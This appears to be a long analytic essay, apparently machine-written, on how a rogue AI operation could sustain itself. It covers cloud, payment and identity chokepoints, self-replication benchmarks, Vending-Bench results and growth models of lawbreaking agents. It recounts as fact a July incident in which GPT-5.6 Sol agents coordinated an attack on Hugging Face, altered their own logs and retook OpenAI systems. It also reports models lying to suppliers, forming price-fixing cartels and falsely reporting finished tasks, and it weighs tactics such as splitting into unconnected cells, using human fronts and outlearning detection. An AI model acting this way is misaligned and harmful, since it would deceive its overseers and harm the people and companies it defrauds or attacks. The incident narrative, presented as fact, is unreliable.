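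A model can also hinder crime by refusing to take part. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break important laws for them. The law would give agents duties, but not necessarily rights. The case is strongest in government, where a leader now needs human officials to carry out an illegal order. Organisations might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in such high-stakes settings.

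O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their user. They argue that henchmen could be better accomplices than people, because henchmen would have no selfish reason to accept a plea bargain and their memories might be erasable. They also expect substantial demand for henchmen unless the law discourages it, since an agent that refuses to break the law is less useful to a user who wants to break it.

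A refusal can deprive the criminal of a whole workforce, because if one copy reliably refuses, the other 199 probably will too. But it does not expose the criminal as a report would. The criminal can then look for another model, so the proposal works only to the extent that lawless models are hard to obtain or use.

It is also hard to make a model follow the law reliably. According to *Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's published rules already required its models to comply with applicable laws. GPT-5.6 Sol agents still took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards.

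### Would different models trust each other?

OpenAI made both of the models that cooperated on the same board in the July incident, so they may have had similar tendencies. Cooperating would be riskier for models from different developers, because they differ so much in how readily they report wrongdoing. Suppose an operation has 100 copies of a model with a 1 per cent yearly chance of informing, and adds 100 copies of another with a 20 per cent chance. If copies of the same model all act alike but the two models act independently, the operation's yearly chance of exposure rises from 1 to about 21 per cent.

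A trait that identifies one model may not identify another, so an operation that mixes two models is less likely to lose everything at once. However, it faces more risk from informants.

Agents may also trust copies too easily. A comment on *Why did my model do that?* says that when an earlier copy of the model R1 appealed to their shared identity, R1 reasoned that they must have the same ethical views. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an investigator could gain an agent's trust by posing as its copy. An agent can check whether a file on its own computer is an exact copy of its software, but a message from another computer does not prove what wrote it. A digital signature proves only that the sender has a particular key, and an investigator who captures a copy may get its key too.

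Different models could still trade through escrow or deposits, as human criminals do, but these wouldn't give them much reason to trust each other with a long project.

### Can the logs give them away?

Two smugglers can make a deal in a café and leave no record, but agents on separate computers usually have to send messages, and many also write out their reasoning. In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages and estimated that their transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Nearly all the agents' messages began with the same two letters, which helped investigators pick out about 1.2 million entries from a collection of 20 million.

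The victim, Hugging Face, also had records, and used AI tools to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to SecurityBrief UK. A rogue AI operation could delete its own logs but could not easily delete those of every company it dealt with or attacked.

But investigators cannot always trust logs. About 7 per cent of the agents altered some of their own logs, mostly in small experiments meant to help them fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt to erase earlier records but could not rule one out. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors, and they could not be sure it hadn't misled them.

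Logs also do little good if nobody reads them in time. OpenAI had systems that checked models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What replaces the death of the founder?

A human criminal business may collapse when its founder dies or goes to prison, because the founder's contacts and reputation are hard to pass on. The founder of the July message board passed on its work by sending a file. But early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. They included all eleven agents the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. The attack seems to have suffered from losing its leaders, even though other copies had the same basic abilities.

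Some of the group's work outlasted the agents that did it. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of one of the company's internal systems. The later agents did not need to know or trust the earlier ones to use their work.

For software, losing access to the model is a much greater danger than losing one leader. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work that used the research model's family and locked away the files needed to run it. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Police can rarely stop every member of a human gang at once, but OpenAI could stop nearly all the agents because it controlled the computers they ran on. If an agent had started copies on computers elsewhere, those copies could have kept running.

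## What would a rogue AI operation still need from the lawful world?

A rogue AI operation that had got away from its developer's computers would need others, electricity to run them and money to pay for both. Lawful companies supply most of these things, and they can refuse. The main chokepoints are:

| Need | Who can withhold it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Manufacturers, dealers, governments | A US licence to export the best AI chips to China and some other countries |
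| Hosting and electricity | Cloud companies, data centres, power companies | Few identity checks on people who rent computers |
| Money and payments | Banks, crypto exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Checks on customers, and reports of suspicious payments |
| A verified identity | Governments that issue documents, companies that inspect them | A real person behind each bank account |
| Legal ownership | Courts, company registries | An owner that is a person or an organisation |
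| Physical work | Workers, hiring platforms | Criminal penalties for knowingly helping with a crime |

### Chips, servers and electricity

The strongest AI models need expensive equipment. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. That is nearly all the memory on a server with eight top-end AI chips. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight American homes. It can run many copies of the model at once, but an operation the size of a large company might want 1,000 servers. At $20 an hour each, renting them would cost about $175 million a year, more than a fifth of what all ransomware victims paid in 2025.

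The American export rules control where chips go but mostly don't cover who rents them, so they would do little to stop an operation from renting chips in Virginia. Checking cloud customers would be more useful. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule two years later. Cloud companies often ask for a phone number and a payment card anyway, mainly to prevent fraud.

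Hosting bans have mostly inconvenienced human criminals rather than stopped them. People who ran booter services changed servers so often that it was routine maintenance. A small rogue AI operation might manage the same. A large one would find it harder, because few companies have 1,000 top-end servers to spare, and those that do would probably want to know who was paying.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems that earn money, rent computers and copy themselves without human help. Such a system lasts only if it starts copies faster than other people shut them down. Suppose that each week it starts 30 new copies for every 100 already running. If hosting companies remove 20 of every 100 each week, the number of copies doubles in a little over seven weeks. If they remove 40, it halves in about six and a half. Hosting companies can therefore defeat the operation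 without catching every copy, but they have to keep searching for new ones.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes an experiment with software of this kind, run on a replica of the Bitcoin network and of the market for rented servers. A human starts the first agent, and later ones rent their own servers and inherit its economic settings. The experiment could test whether the budget worked, but not whether a real hosting company would refuse the customer.

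### Who will take an AI system's money?

An operation that rents its computers has to earn at least what it spends. Qu and colleagues write this condition as

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period and C is its total cost for running the model, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. They cite one AI agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and another system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent with that income and that cost would have $32 a week left over.

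Qu and colleagues also cite a test of freelance jobs in which leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since, so earning enough is probably a smaller obstacle now. They warn that an agent built to maximise revenue might discover that crime pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this.

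The agent also has to receive and spend the money. American banks must collect a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. Since 2018, when a company opens an account, they have also had to identify at least one living person who controls it. Cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States must register with the Treasury and run anti-money-laundering programmes. In the European Union, companies that transfer cryptocurrency have had to collect details of the sender and recipient since the end of 2024, and from July 2027 they will be banned from keeping anonymous accounts.

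An agent could hold money without a bank by using a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the coins. But it would still need suppliers willing to accept them. The most convenient coins for paying bills are stablecoins, whose issuers keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze their coins in anybody's wallet. A 2025 American law, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, requires issuers to have this power and to use it when lawfully ordered.

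### How much criminal money do the authorities recover?

Human criminals lose little of what they make to confiscation. The Royal Gazette reports an estimate by Interpol and the UN's drugs and crime office that authorities confiscate less than 1 per cent of criminal proceeds. In the European Union the rate is less than 2 per cent, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, rates more than 80 per cent of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness at recovering assets (FATF, 2025). At a rate of 2 per cent, a criminal who makes $1 million loses $20,000, which is less than many launderers charge.

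Borders are one reason. EU countries have to carry out each other's orders to freeze or confiscate property. According to the European Commission's report *on the application of Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2026), they recognised more than 2,700 freezing orders between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024 but reported carrying out only a little over 1,500. For confiscation orders, the figures were about 800 and 370. Some of the difference may be due to poor record-keeping, since several countries sent incomplete data.

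The average time to recognise and carry out a freezing order ranged from 10 days to several months. Authorities have 48 hours to decide on an urgent order and another 48 to carry it out, but software can move cryptocurrency in minutes. Seven countries told the European Commission of cases in which the property had disappeared or nobody could find it.

Stablecoin issuers are much faster. After the theft of more than $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, Circle froze $823 million and Tether froze more than $1.5 billion (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*). This was about 37 per cent of the stolen money, and it cut the estimated loss to between $3 billion and $4 billion. But some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers, so the speed also harmed other people (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance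 Hack*).

Tether's overall record is much less impressive. A law firm's guide, EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, puts its freezes over 12 months at $2.24 billion, in 4,858 wallet addresses. According to crypto.news, the tracing company TRM Labs estimates that illicit cryptocurrency flows reached $158 billion in 2025. Tether's freezes come to about 1.4 per cent of that, close to the European confiscation rate. Most illicit money clearly gets through, although the comparison understates what Tether achieves, because the same stolen coins can count several times as they move between wallets and Tether cannot freeze other companies' coins.

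The Binance freezes probably worked better because a large company noticed the theft at once and knew where the coins had gone. A fraud victim may take weeks to realise what has happened, and the buyer of an illegal service has no reason to report the payment. A rogue AI operation that stole one large sum could therefore lose much of it within hours, while one that sold illegal services might keep almost all of its income.

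An AI system would also have trouble getting frozen money back. Only 3.6 per cent of the addresses on Tether's blacklist have ever come off it, according to EMM Legal, and in 2025 Tether permanently destroyed more than half the coins it had frozen. To contest a freeze, somebody has to come forward as the owner.

### Why can an AI system not own anything?

Courts recognise people and organisations, such as companies and states, as legal persons, who can own property, make contracts and sue. Software is something a legal person owns, not a legal person itself. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that explicitly deny legal personhood to AI. When an AI system causes harm, victims have to sue its developer or the people who used it.

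An agent could control $1 million in cryptocurrency through a secret key without legally owning it. If a thief took the coins, the agent could not sue. A government that seized them could also keep them more easily, because anyone who contests a forfeiture in an American court has to show a legal interest in the property. A drug dealer can't sue over a drug deal either, but unlike the agent, the dealer can own a house and sue a builder who leaves the roof unfinished.

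Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 and 2015 that a company could fill this gap. Someone would set up a limited liability company, a common American form of business, under an agreement requiring the company to follow a software system's decisions. That person would then give up their membership, leaving the company with no human members. The company could still own property, make contracts and sue, and the software would in effect control it.

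The uniform law that many states use as a model requires such a company to dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thought the company's own agreement might override this. Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the laws, and that they do not allow a company to continue indefinitely without members. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. LoPucki expected companies run by software to have their greatest advantage over companies run by people in crime. If one state banned them, they could register in another.

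Even if Bayern is right, such a company would be of limited use to a rogue operation. It could own servers and sue a landlord, but no court would enforce its fraudulent deals. In any lawsuit, the other side could demand documents and ask who ran the company. A bank would also still require the name of a living person in control. That check has mattered more since March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their real owners to the government.

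Qu and colleagues discuss a limited form of legal personality for a different purpose, to give victims somebody to sue. The law could require an AI system to carry insurance and let courts fine it, without giving it human rights. But developers could then avoid liability by leaving the system to pay for harm they had caused. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let courts freeze or seize the system's funds while the people who enabled or profited from it remain liable.

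### Hiring people

Some tasks require a person to be physically present, such as replacing a broken server, collecting a parcel or signing a document in front of an official. AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks through websites, and Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that traffics drugs by recruiting human contractors.

Hiring people brings back problems that an AI operation avoids by copying agents, because workers want pay and can inform on it. A gang can hire a teenage attacker who knows only a username, but someone who looks after a building full of servers knows where the building is. A worker could also keep the money or the equipment, and the AI system could not sue. It also could not threaten anyone in person without hiring more people.

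### What could AI models obtain by themselves in 2025?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests called *RepliBench* to find out how much of this AI models could do without human help. It divides the problem into four parts. A model has to obtain its own weights (the files that contain its parameters), obtain money or computing power, start a copy on new computers, and keep the copy running without people regaining control of it. The 20 families of tasks include signing up for an account with a cloud company and starting a copy that can start a further copy. The researchers used isolated computers and imitations of real companies where they could.

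The seven models AISI tested in 2025 were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, renting a suitable computer and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simple customer-identity check, and AISI concluded that they would have serious trouble using ordinary financial services without human help. The models also struggled to set up copies that kept running and to take weights from more realistically protected systems.

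The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, or on 9 if only the hardest versions count. These scores overstate how reliable the model is, because it passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of passing. Outside a test, a cloud company or bank might close the account after the second failed attempt.

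Models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than lack of ability. They sometimes noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or said they had finished when they had done nothing. AISI treats failure on some of the tasks as evidence that a model probably could not replicate in the real world, but it does not treat passing all of them as proof that it could.

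Scores rose quickly on the 11 of the 20 families that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. Models remained better at getting money and computing than at starting copies and keeping them running. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of the four parts, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

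The failure on identity checks is probably the most outdated result. AISI expected scores on that test to improve substantially, because better image generators appeared soon after the testing. Banks can also improve their checks, so it is hard to say whether they have become easier to pass.

### Could stolen computers replace rented ones?

The newest results come from Anthropic, where Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. An operation that did this would need no cloud company, bank or identity document, because the devices' owners would unknowingly supply the computing and electricity.

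Small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype of a computer virus that runs an AI model on the machines it infects.

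Zhou and Freeman warn that such a system would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. They also expect it to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month.

A thousand television boxes could not replace a data centre, however, because each can run only a small model, and slowly. An operation that relied on them could run many agents, but not very capable ones. Stolen time on data-centre chips would be far more useful, but those chips are expensive and their owners have good reason to notice unauthorised use. Theft therefore looks more likely to sustain a small operation than a large one.

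### Does dependence make a large operation fragile?

A rogue AI operation would become easier to notice as it rented more computers, which is one reason to think its need for them would limit its size. Suppose it rents equally from 20 cloud companies, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing it in a given month. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If that company only closes the account, the operation loses a twentieth of its computers and can carry on, but if it also warns the other 19, the operation could lose nearly all of them. The limit therefore depends on how well companies share information, as OpenAI and WhatsApp did about a Cambodian fraud network.

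*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system to make such refusals routine. Every AI agent would have to register each copy when making it, and registered agents would have to report any unregistered ones they met. The law could also hold a responsible person or company liable for what an unregistered copy did. The proposal would not stop anyone from copying an open-weight model onto private hardware, but it would make it harder for an unregistered copy to get computing, payments and data from others.

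Qu and colleagues disagree, arguing that an operation can spread over many companies and countries, so control by cloud providers or governments affects "prevalence, not existence". Human crime supports this view, since criminals depend on most of the same suppliers and still keep about 98 per cent of what they make. But human criminals have documents, relatives and houses, and can live on cash for months while their accounts are frozen. A rogue AI operation would lose its rented servers when it stopped paying for them, so losing access to money could be as serious for it as arrest is for a human gang.

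A human front could supply the missing identity by opening accounts and signing leases. But the front would legally own everything and could take it all without fear of a lawsuit, and the police could arrest them. A front might still cooperate for a large share of the profits, as many have done for human criminals. This therefore seems a more realistic way for an operation to grow than using television boxes.

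A willing state could supply far more, including chips, electricity and protection from arrest, much as North Korea supports its hackers. But the operation would then depend on one supplier instead of many, and a government that owned the data centre could switch it off. The operation would also no longer be rogue, unless the government had lost control of its own system.

Nobody has yet had to deal with any of these cases. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates what AI agents have already done from what they might do. They have broken out of the systems meant to contain them and into other people's, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Sourbut, who co-authored RepliBench, still classes a full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

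## Would an AI that breaks the law outgrow those that keep it?

Suppose two AI agents each start with $1 million. One works for a lawful company that can borrow, so its money grows by 33 per cent a year, as in the earlier loan example. The other breaks the law and gets no loans. It earns 60 per cent a year, but each year there is a chance h that the authorities seize its money and shut it down. If it reinvests everything, its money grows on average by a factor of

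1.6(1 − h)

a year. When h is 10 per cent, the factor is 1.44, so the lawbreaker leads. It falls behind once h passes about 17 per cent.

| Yearly risk of losing everything | Average growth per year | Chance of lasting ten years | Average size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 60% | $66 million |
| 10% | 44% | 35% | $38 million |
| 17% | 33% | 16% | $17 million |
| 30% | 12% | 3% | $3 million |
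| Lawful agent | 33% | 100% | $17 million |

The averages are misleading for a single operation. At a 10 per cent risk, a lawbreaker that survives ten years has $110 million, but 65 per cent of lawbreakers don't survive that long and have nothing. Anyone who cares about the survival of one particular operation might prefer the lawful $17 million. However, a hundred unconnected lawbreakers would together have about $3.8 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for a hundred lawful agents.

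The figures in this model are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the lawbreaker earns 60 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk of seizure, it has to earn about 48 per cent to keep up with the lawful company. If it earned only 15 per cent, as the lawful company does before borrowing, it would fall behind even with no risk of seizure. The model also assumes that a criminal operation can keep earning 60 per cent as it grows, but ransomware groups claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 for about the same income.

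Other assumptions favour the lawful agent. Its company has $3 million of assets, two-thirds of them funded by borrowing, so a fall of a third in their value would wipe out the company's own money. If there were a 5 per cent chance of that each year, the lawbreaker would stay ahead until its own annual risk of seizure reached 21 per cent. If a seizure took only half of the lawbreaker's money and let it keep operating, the threshold would be about 34 per cent.

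### One large lawbreaker or many small ones?

A growing operation rents more computers and deals with more people, so its risk probably rises. Suppose h is 10 per cent at $1 million and rises by two percentage points each time the operation doubles. It reaches 17 per cent at about $11 million, a little over five years after the start. Above that size, the operation still grows, but more slowly on average than a lawful agent. Average growth stops only at around $14 billion. In the model, as in Reuter's theory, illegality slows growth but sets no maximum size, because a lucky operation can keep escaping.

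The operation could instead split its $11 million among eleven unconnected ones. Each would face a risk of only 10 per cent, and together they would grow by 44 per cent a year on average. A group of small lawbreakers could therefore thrive even if a single operation with the same total capital would fail.

This works only if the eleven are unconnected. If catching one always exposed the rest, the group would have a 69 per cent chance of losing everything in a year, and its average size would halve. Even if each capture had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the others, average growth would drop to about 30 per cent, slightly below the lawful agent's. Exchanging money or messages would link them, as would any traits that copies share. To stay safe, they would have to give up most of the help they could offer each other.

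### Skill, policing and a respectable front

The annual risk of being caught may also change. Suppose it starts at 20 per cent but falls by a fifth each year because the agent learns to avoid detection. The authorities would then never catch about 35 per cent of such operations. If the risk stayed constant, even at 1 per cent, they would eventually catch them all. An agent that improves faster than the police is therefore much more dangerous than one whose risk starts low but stays constant.

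Lawful agents can improve policing too, as Hugging Face's AI systems did when they detected the July intrusion. If a lawbreaker's yearly risk of being caught starts at 10 per cent and rises by two percentage points a year, only 12 per cent of lawbreakers last ten years. The average size of all lawbreakers, including those caught, is then $13 million, less than the lawful agent's $17 million. It is hard to say which side would improve faster, because the police can learn from every operation they catch, while a lawbreaker has to hide only itself.

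An AI that acts through a lawful company could do better than either agent in the model, because it could break the law and still borrow. Suppose hidden fraud raises the company's return on assets from 15 to 20 per cent. With $3 million of assets, it earns $480,000 after paying $120,000 in interest, or 48 per cent of its own $1 million. If exposure costs it a third of its own money but it survives, as Volkswagen and Wells Fargo did, it stays ahead of an honest company as long as the yearly chance of exposure is below about 30 per cent.

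AI agents already run small businesses in this way, with no known intention to commit fraud. A project that began with one vending machine led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, then had three leading models start 15 real businesses in November 2026 in a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Each business got $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a payment service (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). A rogue operation would struggle to get most of these.

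All 15 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, and sold nothing. Few new businesses make a profit within 77 hours, so the test is weak evidence about long-term growth, but it suggests that a bank account and a capable model are not enough to earn 33 per cent, let alone 60.

### Did dishonest models earn more in simulations?

Simulated businesses allow longer tests. Petersson (2025) built *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending machine business, partly to measure whether AI models could acquire capital, which many hypothetical AI disasters require. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In a variant called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

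Early in 2026, cheating and high earnings seemed to go together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena, according to the news site Futurism. In May, Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests another reason it earned less. The model reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7, and probably forgot more. It earned more when it reasoned less, but still not as much as Opus 4.7.

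Other results suggest the opposite. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won with honest tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Its source is Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

By September the comparison had become harder, because all three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which kept goods it had not paid for, averaged $14,428, while Opus 5.5, which invented price histories, averaged $9,235. Dishonesty alone cannot explain the gap between them, so skill presumably matters more. A fairer test would be to run the same model many times with and without a ban on lying.

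Price-fixing was common among some models but did not always last. In June, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors. Like New York's bookmakers, the models could not go to court to enforce an illegal agreement.

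Andon Labs scores models only on their final bank balance and instructs them to do whatever it takes to maximise it. A lie costs a model money only if a simulated supplier, customer or competitor reacts to it, so the results don't show whether crime is profitable when somebody enforces the law. Suppose lying raises a model's balance from $10,000 to $11,000. About a 9 per cent chance of losing everything would cancel the gain, so even light enforcement could reverse the ranking.

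Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the simulation and wondered whether failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth.

### Could lawful agents copy whatever works?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a more general version of this contest. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with different aims controls 1 per cent. If people divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group gained influence as effectively as the AI did, people would keep their 99 per cent. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they could, because for any strategy the AI might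 use, a group with similar resources has one that works about as well. The influence they gain must also be flexible, like money or computing power, so they can decide later how to use it.

Lawful agents will not copy theft or fraud, but the assumption can still hold if they have something equally effective, such as loans, courts and help from the police. They also benefit from a head start. If lawbreakers began with 1 per cent of resources and grew by 44 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 33 per cent, they would need about 58 years to catch up, or 25 if the authorities never caught any of them. Nobody could sustain such growth rates for that long, but a small advantage in growth takes a long time to overcome a large difference in size.

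Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. If people cannot make capable AI systems share their aims, they cannot use AI to match a hostile system's planning. It may also be easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals whose success is easy to check, such as profit, than ones that pursue a good life for future generations. Simple goals may also be easier to coordinate around. People have to spend resources on staying alive, and somebody may persuade them to want the wrong things.

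Threats are a particular problem for lawful agents. If a rogue operation demands $10 million from a city and threatens a blackout that would cost the city $50 million, paying looks cheaper, and the city cannot make an equivalent threat against software that runs elsewhere. The argument about the 99 groups depends on the assumption that whatever one side loses, the other gains. But a blackout destroys value without giving it to anyone, so the side with less to lose from it has an advantage. The city could still refuse to pay as a matter of policy, to discourage further demands.

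### Would legal rights give AI a reason to obey?

The growth model compares crime with a lawful return of 33 per cent, but an AI system with aims of its own cannot earn that return for itself today, because its owner keeps the profits and can switch it off or retrain it. Crime may therefore look better to it than obedience, at almost any risk of seizure.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects people to shut it down, since it has nothing more to lose. The paper proposes letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then be fined or barred from certain kinds of business, with small penalties for small offences.

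They are mainly concerned that an AI might try to disempower humanity, which they model as a game. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would get more if neither attacked than if both did.

Salib and Goldstein think a mere promise not to delete an AI would be unreliable, because people would lose by keeping it and might later break it. Trade, however, benefits both sides. In their example, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

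That calculation gives future exchanges the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that valuing them less would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But more exchanges are not always enough. If each exchange has a 99.9 per cent chance of leading to another, the formula for repeated dealing gives a total value of 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, however long trade might continue. Trade is worth more than attacking only if that chance is above 99.94 per cent. If each exchange brought in 300 instead of 3, a chance above 94 per cent would be enough. Rights would therefore work best where trade was valuable compared with what an AI could seize.

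Even then, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights early would show that people intend to cooperate. They also acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might gain nothing from trade. An AI short of computer chips could benefit from hiring people to maintain its servers, since people do not need those chips to live, but one short of electricity might prefer to take the power that people were using.

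Owning property could also help a moderately powerful AI become extremely powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely. A rogue operation would ignore these limits, which would give it an advantage in the growth model. If the limits cut a lawful AI's growth from 33 to 20 per cent, breaking the law would bring higher average growth as long as the yearly risk of losing everything stayed below 25 per cent.

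Rights would also give a dishonest AI the legal identity it needs to open accounts and borrow money, which could help it hide fraud inside a lawful business. The AI would have property to lose, but a fine would deter it only if someone was likely to discover the fraud.
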